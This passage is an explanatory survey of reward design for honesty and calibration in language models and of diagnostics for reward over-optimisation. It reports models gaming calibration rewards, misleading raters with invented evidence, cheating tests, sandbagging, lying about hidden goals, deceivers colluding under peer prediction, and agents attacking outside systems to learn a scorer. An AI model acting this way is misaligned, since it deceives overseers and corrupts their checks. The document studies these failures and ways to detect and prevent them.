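| Brier alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | Yes |
| Logarithm alone | ln c | ln(1 − c) | Yes |
| Correctness plus logarithm | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | Yes |
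| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | No |
| Brier–log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | No |

The model can't game a correctness-only reward, but that reward gives it no reason to state its confidence honestly. Adding a correctness reward to the logarithmic score doesn't prevent deliberate errors, because a correct answer with very low confidence still incurs a very large penalty. If the model has a 50% chance of being right, honest reporting has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberate error with a confidence near 0 receives almost 0. Deliberate errors therefore have the higher expected reward on any question the model gets right less than about 65% of the time.

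Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems and on questions about supplied texts. They observed models gaming some of the questions under the rewards that permit it, an effect that earlier experiments had not clearly shown. The rewards that pass the test resisted gaming.

Rewards that pass can still differ in the errors they discourage. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under RLCR and 3.6 under the hybrid. In the experiments, rewards that punish overconfidence more heavily tended to make models underconfident, and the reverse also held.

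They also connect these scores to the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine testing the model at every threshold t from 0 to 1, and treating a stated confidence c as a decision to answer wherever t is below c. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one earns

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = −c²

These are the RLCR rewards. Training with RLCR therefore amounts to training on all the penalties at once, without ever letting the model refuse.

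Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, combine a Brier penalty with an option to abstain. They measure confidence as the average probability of the output's tokens instead of asking the model to state it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, in either case minus half the squared difference between confidence and correctness. A wrong answer never gets more than −1, so the model can't increase its reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

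The reward for abstaining depends on the other rollouts for the same question. If one is right and three are wrong, the probability that the model's accuracy on this question is below 50% is 0.81, assuming all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. The reward for abstaining is then 0.31. With three right and one wrong, it is −0.31. Zhang and colleagues report a 30.8% reduction in the average gap between confidence and accuracy, across two models and three datasets. If every rollout for a question abstains, the method provides no reward signal, so it can't correct a model that already refuses everything.

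### Adjustable confidence targets

A user may want a guess in one situation and near certainty in another. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow a target t written in the prompt. At t = 0.9, the model should answer only if its answer is at least 90% likely to be right. Explicit risk thresholding, an earlier method, trained on random targets with the penalty t/(1 − t), but the resulting model behaved the same at every target.

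He and colleagues trace this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. A group with one gives no gradient. When there are two, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size, the only part of the reward that distinguishes the targets. They therefore subtract the mean reward without dividing.

The penalty rises from 9 at t = 0.9 to 99 at t = 0.99, so prompts with high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable. Multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 1 − t fixes this without moving the threshold. At t = 0.9, a correct answer then receives a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one receives −0.9. But with this scaling in place from the start, the model again failed to distinguish the targets. The paper's method, RLEC, therefore begins with the full penalty and introduces the scaling gradually.

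Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-4B's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. The model didn't learn to abstain on every question, perhaps because training still rewarded answers to prompts with low targets.

The next table compares RLEC with RLCR. For RLCR, software applies the target to the model's stated confidence. Forced accuracy is the accuracy when the model must answer every question. Shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions falls below the target. In the last column, a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0.

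| Model | Training | Forced accuracy | Shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Neither method reduced forced accuracy by more than a percentage point. RLEC came closer to its targets, but RLCR had the better average score on the smaller model. RLCR's control was coarser because its model stated confidences only in steps of 0.1.

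These averages pool all the questions, so they hide a failure on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, the larger model had a forced accuracy below 10%, and its shortfall was about 0.37 with either method. Both methods had taught the model to hold back on many kinds of question, but not reliably on facts it had never learned.

Stating the rewards in the prompt can reduce the share of answers that are wrong, even without training. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering is the better choice only when the chance of being correct is above 70%. The prompt also asked for a confidence and included short principles about truthfulness. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of a set of obscure factual questions and got 36% of those wrong, compared with 53% when it answered nearly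 everything. Keeping the same number of answers, but selecting those with the highest stated confidence, did slightly better for this model, with 32% wrong. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable effects and made Llama-3-8B refuse 99.8% of the questions.

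## Rewarding honest reports

An honest speaker says what they believe, even if they are mistaken or the listener would prefer a falsehood. Penalizing wrong answers and scoring stated confidence encourage a model to report its uncertainty, but both methods require an answer key. Developers often have no such key for a model's reports about its own work, such as whether it cut corners in a long program.

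Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement that the model producing it believes to be false. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and it excludes sincere mistakes. They chose it because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could in principle detect using only the model.

The table shows four cases in which a model tells a user about a program it has written. The user can't test the program.

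| Model's belief | Its report | Fact | Honest | True | Likely approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works | "It works" | It fails | Yes | No | High |
| It fails | "It works" | It fails | No | No | High |
| It fails | "It works" | It works | No | Yes | High |
| It fails | "It fails" | It fails | Yes | Yes | Lower |

The first two rows have the same report and fact, but one is a mistake and the other is a lie. A judge who sees only the report and the fact must give both the same reward. Rewarding honesty therefore requires more evidence of what the model believes.

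### Raters who can't check the answer

A rater who can't check a claim has to judge it by how convincing it looks. Suppose raters accept 70% of answers that include a quotation and 50% of those that don't, whether or not the answer is right. Adding an invented quotation then raises the expected reward by 0.2, while getting the answer right adds nothing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with human raters. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

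The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple tests that raters tended to write. The raters then judged outputs from before and after training. Training raised the raters' approval but barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

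| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more plausible evidence, and their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' outputs became more accurate, and the wrong ones misled raters far less often.

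Later work casts doubt on how well this experiment represents ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never saw the passage. The language model saw only its opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. When they repeated the original training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

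Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short, but doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

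The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they withheld the passage on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents, and that cutting long prompts is common practice. But a reward model that has never seen the passage can reward a correct answer only by accident. Their experiment shows what happens when a language model is trained on such a reward, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces the same result. Both sides accept that the incentive to mislead exists.

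### Confessions

One way round the problem is to reward the model separately for reporting what is wrong with its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such a method. Training goes as follows:

1. The model answers the prompt and gets its usual reward, which may combine correctness, helpfulness, style and safety.
2. A system message then asks the model for a confession, a report on the answer it has just given.
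3. The model lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have met, says whether the answer met each one and gives its evidence. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered.
5. Training applies this second reward only to the confession.

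In terms of the policy gradient, with A₁ as the advantage for the answer and A₂ as the advantage for the confession, the update is

A₁ ∇log p(answer | prompt) + A₂ ∇log p(confession | prompt, answer)

An ordinary sequence-level reward would give every token the same weight, so a reward for the confession would also change the probability of the answer. With separate rewards, a model that cheated in its answer keeps the reward for cheating and receives another for admitting it. Both rewards still change the same parameters, so confession training could affect the answers indirectly.

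OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, in this way and tested it on prompts designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it broke an instruction in 20% of its answers, it would have concealed or missed about a fifth of the violations.

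When a confession missed a violation, it was usually because the instructions were unclear or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. These confessions were honest but untrue by the definition above. The method also worked when the model answered without reasoning first.

### Why admitting a fault may be easier than hiding it

The reward model that scores confessions can be fooled, just like the one that scores answers. Barak, Wu and colleagues, who worked on the method at OpenAI, argue that honesty can still be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a hard programming task gives the model a 10% chance of finding a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false claim of success might also fool the reward model 50% of the time. But the model can instead admit the trick and point to the exact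 line of code that does it. If the reward model accepts this admission more than 50% of the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than lying.

The judge's work is also easier, because checking one fault the model has reported takes less effort than searching a whole answer for faults.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting where the answers broke instructions. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

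Word counts suit the method because anyone can confirm a miscount once the confession mentions it. Results on other tests varied more. In a later run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training generally made the model more likely to link any misbehaviour to a specific instruction it had failed to follow, but changed little when the model had behaved well.

Confessions got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The prompt included a warning that developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did this to stay below the threshold. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers agreed that confessions are better at revealing what a model did than why. Finding out why usually takes an experiment, such as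 running the same prompt without the threat.

### Faults that the judge can't see

Commenters' strongest criticism concerned faults that a judge wouldn't find unaided. Several compared confessions with eliciting latent knowledge, an older research problem about how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. A model could learn to say what a human inspector would say after reading the answer. That report matches an honest one whenever the inspector would have found the fault, and it receives just as much reward when the inspector would have missed it. More training data doesn't remove this error, because it always favours the same kind of report.

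One commenter gave an example in which the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation of it and marking the confession as inaccurate. If an accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a confession that lists only a few trivial faults earns 0.999 on average, while one that explains the tampering earns 0.95.

The researchers replied that they were giving the judge more computing power and adding a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering. But with these numbers, the penalty would have to exceed 49, because the judge would impose it only once in a thousand cases. The commenter suggested a bonus for the worst fault that a confession accurately describes. A bonus of just over 0.05 would be enough, since the model would receive it 95% of the time. But a bonus also rewards inventing serious faults that the judge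 can't rule out. If it ever affected the training of the answer, it would also reward misbehaving in order to confess.

Another reply was that a model can rarely be sure what it can get away with, so admitting everything is the safer choice. This is more persuasive for obvious cheating than for sandbagging on a vague task, where even an honest explanation may not convince the judge. Another suggestion was to train on tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, so that the judge knows what to look for. For this to work, the model would have to be equally candid about cheats nobody had planted, and it might not be if it could recognise the planted ones.

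Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with monitoring the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. They warn that a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. Their experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept that reveals bad behaviour without preventing it.

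### Training on examples of honesty

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic looked for ways to make a model honest when no judge can check its statements. They needed test cases where they knew a model was lying, so they collected five situations in which Claude models make false statements despite evidence that they know the truth.

| Testbed | Where the model is dishonest | Evidence that it knows better |
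|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Multiple-choice questions from a user who seems to intend harm | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password Lock | Mathematics problems without a password | It solves them when given the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Denies knowing of an encrypted instruction | It follows such instructions |
| Auditing game | Denies having a hidden goal | Its behaviour serves the goal, and some prompts get it to describe the goal |
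| MASK | Denies a fact because of a role it has been given | It states the fact when nothing pushes it to lie |

The methods they compared could not use labels from these testbeds, because a developer facing a real lie wouldn't have any. Their most successful method was supervised fine-tuning on unrelated examples. They generated about 10,000 system prompts that encouraged deception, such as one that told a car mechanic to play down dangerous brake faults. In the examples, a user asks whether the model has deceptive instructions or whether its last answer was honest, and the model admits the deception. Training used the standard loss on these admissions, so the model learned by imitating them, without a judge rewarding it for honesty.

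Fine-tuning raised the average rate of honest answers across the testbeds from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code or ordinary web text helped much less, so the gain didn't come just from disrupting a fragile habit of lying. Neither steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal states, nor training a separate honest persona did better than simple fine-tuning.

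Lies about the hidden goal were the hardest to undo. Fine-tuning produced honest answers to 36% of the questions about it, compared with 10% for prompting. However, sampling four answers with a good prompt gave at least one honest answer about as often as fine-tuning did in one attempt. This helps an investigator who can confirm a confession once they see it, but it can't be relied on for an automatic reward.

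The researchers also asked models to judge whether quoted transcripts of their own answers contained falsehoods. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5. The unmodified models reached 0.82, and honesty fine-tuning with a suitable prompt raised this to 0.88. Even models trained to tell a particular lie could often identify it in a quoted transcript.

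For three of the testbeds, a separate Claude model labeled which answers were honest, using facts that a real developer wouldn't have. For the other two, Wang and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with and without the pressure to answer wrongly. Even with this help, they weren't always confident in their labels. For example, it is unclear whether the password-locked model believes its wrong solutions. When they had it continue the conversation as the user, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also rejected 40% of its correct ones.

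A model could imitate the training examples by admitting to deception whenever someone asks, so an admission is weak evidence on its own. Most of the lie detectors flagged only about 5% of answers to ordinary questions, which suggests that they weren't flagging answers indiscriminately.

Wang and colleagues consider using an honest version of a model to help reward the original during training, but they didn't test this. A model trained against a lie detector may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest.

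### Peer prediction

Peer prediction gets its evidence from other models' answers. Economists developed it to reward honest reports when nobody knows the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the expert, predicts each answer twice, once without help and once after reading another model's answer. A model earns a higher score the more its answer improves the expert's predictions:

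score of model s = Σ [ log P(answer of t | answer of s) − log P(answer of t) ]

where P is the expert's probability and the sum runs over the models t and over the experts, if there are several.

Two models answer a yes-or-no question. Each believes "yes" half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. The expert knows these odds, so it initially gives the second model's "yes" a probability of 0.5, then raises it to 0.8 after reading "yes" from the first model. Suppose the first model believes "yes" and the second answers honestly.

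| First model's report | Score if the second says "yes" (80%) | Score if the second says "no" (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 | log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 | 0.19 |
| "No" | log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 | log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 | −0.64 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score gives honest reports the highest reward without using the correct answer, so it can't correct an error that the models share. If both models have learned a common myth as fact, repeating it is honest and earns the full reward.

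The main theorem assumes that all the models and experts agree on how likely each combination of beliefs is. Honest answers and honest predictions are then an equilibrium, in which no model or expert can gain by changing only its own behaviour. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average reward.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on these odds is unrealistic. They prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when the odds vary within limits, provided there are enough models and experts drawn from the same population. In the example above, if models' probabilities for an answer can differ by a factor of three, their theorem requires about 1,300 models and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that lying gains at most 0.1. This is a sufficient condition, so fewer may be enough. Their experiments used far smaller groups, and the evidence for groups of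 that size comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

### A tiny expert

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, then answered questions from a collection of 37,079 in fields such as mathematics, medicine and law. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size of Llama. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed a pair, and DPO on 120,000 such pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy. Pairs chosen by asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers worked less well.

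A small expert may even be an advantage. If it can't solve the problem, it has to rely on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The next table compares peer prediction with direct judging by a model of the same size. It gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was right, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

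| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so a developer would first have to test experts on questions with known answers. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 for mathematics and biology, 0.02 for humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The answers were 300 to 1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, so the score depends far more on how well the expert predicts the reasoning than on how well it predicts the final answer.

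### When models collude

The theorem covers the case where one model lies while the others stay honest. In the yes-or-no example, if both models swap "yes" and "no", each still averages 0.19, the same as if both were honest. If both always say "yes", each earns 0.47 on every question, provided the expert still predicts as though they were honest. If the expert accounted for this strategy, it would predict "yes" from the start, and the reward would fall to zero. The theorem allows experts to adjust in this way, but the training experiment used a fixed model as the expert.

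Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four Llama models with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers outscored the honest models once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed when three of the four were deceivers. With this smaller expert, a single model that switched from honesty to deception scored lower on average in every group.

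In these tests the deceivers followed fixed instructions and could not adapt to the score. The training run used a fixed set of answers from four models, only one of which was instructed to deceive. If models instead trained on fresh rollouts against a fixed expert, they could learn that giving the same answer every time scores higher than honesty.

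## Checking a training run for degenerate solutions

A rising training reward shows that the model has learned to earn more reward, but not whether its outputs are better. If the mean reward rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the outputs may be 0.3 better, or they may be 0.1 worse while the judge overrates them by 0.4 more than before.

To check for degenerate solutions, a developer needs measurements that training doesn't optimise, starting with a second judge. Scoring responses to new prompts with the judge used in training can show whether the model has memorised answers to the training prompts, but that judge makes the same kinds of error on the new responses.

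Some errors in the reward are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2026 paper on reward hacking, gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. This judge still ranks all outputs correctly, so choosing the outputs it scores highest does no systematic harm. Errors that favour particular kinds of output are harmful, because training makes those outputs more common.

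### An independent judge

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward but lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward.

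One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small reward model chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. With 100 samples it chose a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results on single prompts were erratic, but the averages followed smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score was

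best-of-n: d(α − βd)

policy gradient: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for the policy gradient. For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.5 in both formulas. Best-of-n then peaks at a KL divergence of 1 and is back at its starting quality at 4. The policy gradient peaks at 7.4 and is back where it started at about 55.

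Larger reward models had a smaller β for the policy gradient, so the language model could train for longer before its quality fell. Making the language model larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which quality peaked.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differ from those the reward model trained on. Random noise in the reward would not produce such a fall. If the reward were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, part of any gain would be noise, but outputs with a higher reward would still be better on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the policy-gradient formula also fits losses such as DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

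Newer judges fail in similar ways. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored answers to a separate set of medical questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

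Accuracy can start to fall early in training, even as reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test was 43 points lower than before training.

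True quality can also level off while the reward keeps rising. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models of similar size. Depending on the pairing, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in the gold score, which levelled off. The language models learned to produce whatever their reward model scored highly. Those trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. The Llama reward model gave high scores to advice on how to look things up, and models trained against it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% respectively.

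Testing the reward model on stored pairs before training is not enough. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models which reason before scoring do better on such tests, but that this advantage often shrinks or reverses when a language model trains against them. The independent judge should come from a different model family, and the model in training shouldn't be able to access it. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a large cyber evaluation had attacked outside systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

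### Comparing outputs of equal length

An independent judge may share the training judge's preference for long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the reward gain from RLHF remains at equal length. They sorted outputs into 20-token length bands and compared the mean reward before and after training within each band. On web questions, where PPO had lengthened answers from 100 to 230 tokens, only 2% of the gain remained, compared with 27% for dialogue and 53% for technical questions. Few web answers from before and after training fell in the same band, but only 15% of the gain remained even with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer.

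They then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On web questions, an AI judge preferred the resulting outputs to those from before training 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On dialogue, the figures were 64% for the length reward and 63% for ordinary PPO. Length itself can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight samples from the model before training won only 48% of the time on web questions, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length training.

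Developers can also correct for length statistically. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that AlpacaEval 2 fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, and then removes the effect of length. This raised AlpacaEval 2's correlation with a public ranking based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), the correction lowered the win rate of a Gemma model trained with DPO from 70.4% to 66.9% and raised that of a Llama model from 39.5% to 41.8%.

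Human judges show length bias too. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reversed which of two outputs was longer and asked the same people to judge them again. It estimates that 6% to 57% of the better output's original advantage remained after removing the part associated with length. Rewriting the outputs may also have changed their quality, so the estimate isn't a clean measure of that bias.

The size of the effect depends on the preference data. Wang and colleagues associated 14% to 30% of the unsupported reward gain with length, and in their data the shorter output won 55.6% of comparisons. A stable output length doesn't prove that a run is healthy. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), Weng, Bi and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash against a reward model, and its outputs grew by only 10%. Its score on difficult chat prompts rose from 28.3 to 60.2, but its score on IFBench,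 which tests following precise instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1.

### Variety

Entropy is the easiest measure of variety to track, because software can compute it from the token probabilities during training. In the science runs of Yang and colleagues, entropy averaged 0.295 late in ordinary training and 0.347 with a modified reward that preserved quality better. The ordinary model's late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

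A model that has learned the right answer should be more certain of it, so low entropy isn't always a fault. High entropy may just mean that the model words one solution in many ways. Counting distinct outputs is more informative if the developer groups samples by final answer or method rather than by wording.

For problems with checkable answers, the most useful measure is coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any try, while another always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model is four times as accurate on a single try, but with 256 tries the first solves practically every problem and the second still solves 40%.

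### Whether reward training narrows what a model can solve

Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that training with rewards for correct answers raised accuracy on one try but lowered success over many tries, often below that of the model before this training. They concluded that such training doesn't give a model new reasoning abilities. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. After about 300 steps, their model's success rate within 256 tries fell below its starting level and kept falling, while its single-try accuracy rose. They attribute this to interference between problems, in which problems the model already solves often supply most of the correct rollouts, and the resulting updates make correct solutions to other problems less likely.

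In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the decline but dispute the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between passes 5 and 20, single-try accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

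Chen and colleagues argue that most updates can't improve the rate of success within 256 tries. If one of eight rollouts on a problem is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and 256 tries will almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem only concentrates the model's outputs. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, the trained model solved more problems within 256 tries on difficult tests than the starting model did.

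The calculation overstates their case a little, because one success in eight can be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has only a 23% chance of a success in 256 tries, so training on it could still help. But if training on unsolved problems can raise the figure above its starting level, as the experiment suggests, a fall in ordinary training doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new. MaxRL's improvements in coverage also support this conclusion.

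*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a reconciliation. It finds that learning hard problems can extend what a model solves but makes it forget easy ones, which hides the gain on heavily trained subjects. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to the original claim. It concludes that training changes which outputs the model produces but does not reshape how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

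A developer can avoid part of the dispute by counting gains and losses separately. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separately counting the problems that the starting model solved and the trained model no longer solves. If a model gains 10 problems and loses 25, the total shows only a net loss of 15.

### Loss on ordinary text

Held-out cross-entropy is the standard token loss on text the model has never trained on. A developer computes it on the same sample of ordinary text at each checkpoint, which takes one pass and no judge. A rise means the model has become worse at predicting such text.

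The KL divergence used in RLHF can stay small even when the model almost stops producing some kind of output, because it averages over what the trained model writes. Suppose 10% of the reference model's outputs are of some kind, and training reduces that share to one in a million. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.11 nats. But the log-probability of each output of that kind has fallen by 11.5 nats, which can be seen by scoring a sample of such text with both models.

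A more specific test is to track the log-probability that the model being trained assigns to correct solutions written by the starting model. Nguyen and colleagues found that this log-probability fell during training. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger falls in it went with larger falls in the rate of success within 128 tries.

A higher cross-entropy doesn't prove that the outputs are worse. In the energy-based fine-tuning experiments, training on unit tests more than doubled the cross-entropy on held-out code, even though the model solved more programming problems. Cross-entropy is best used alongside the other measures.

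Some losses also need their own checks. For DPO, the check is the log-probability of preferred outputs. For an abstention reward, it is the share of known questions the model still answers. For a loss that divides by length, it is the length of right and wrong answers, measured separately.

### An invented log

The numbers in this log are invented. A developer trains a model against a reward model on a mix of open-ended questions and math problems, and saves four checkpoints. The win rates compare each checkpoint with the starting model.

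| Measure | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Independent judge, win rate | 50% | 61% | 60% | 52% |
| Win rate at equal length | 50% | 58% | 53% | 44% |
| Mean length in tokens | 210 | 260 | 390 | 620 |
| Entropy per token | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Distinct answers among 16 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 3 |
| Problems solved in one try | 31% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
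| Problems solved within 64 tries | 72% | 73% | 67% | 55% |
| Held-out cross-entropy | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.19 | 2.46 |

The first 200 steps really improved the model. The independent judge prefers the new outputs even when they are the same length as the old ones, and the model solves more problems on the first try and no fewer over several tries. Entropy has fallen, but given the other results, this is probably because the model now puts more probability on good answers.

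By step 400 the reward has risen by another 0.11, and the plain win rate looks stable. But the win rate at equal length has dropped from 58% to 53%, so quality has declined and longer answers are keeping the plain win rate up. The share of problems the model solves has risen by one percentage point with a single try but fallen by six points with 64 tries, so the model is concentrating on problems it could already solve.

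At step 600 every measure except the reward is worse than at step 400. The model has probably settled on a long template that the reward model scores too highly. The rise in cross-entropy from 2.10 to 2.46 is consistent with this, since it means the model assigns each token of ordinary text about 30% less probability on average.

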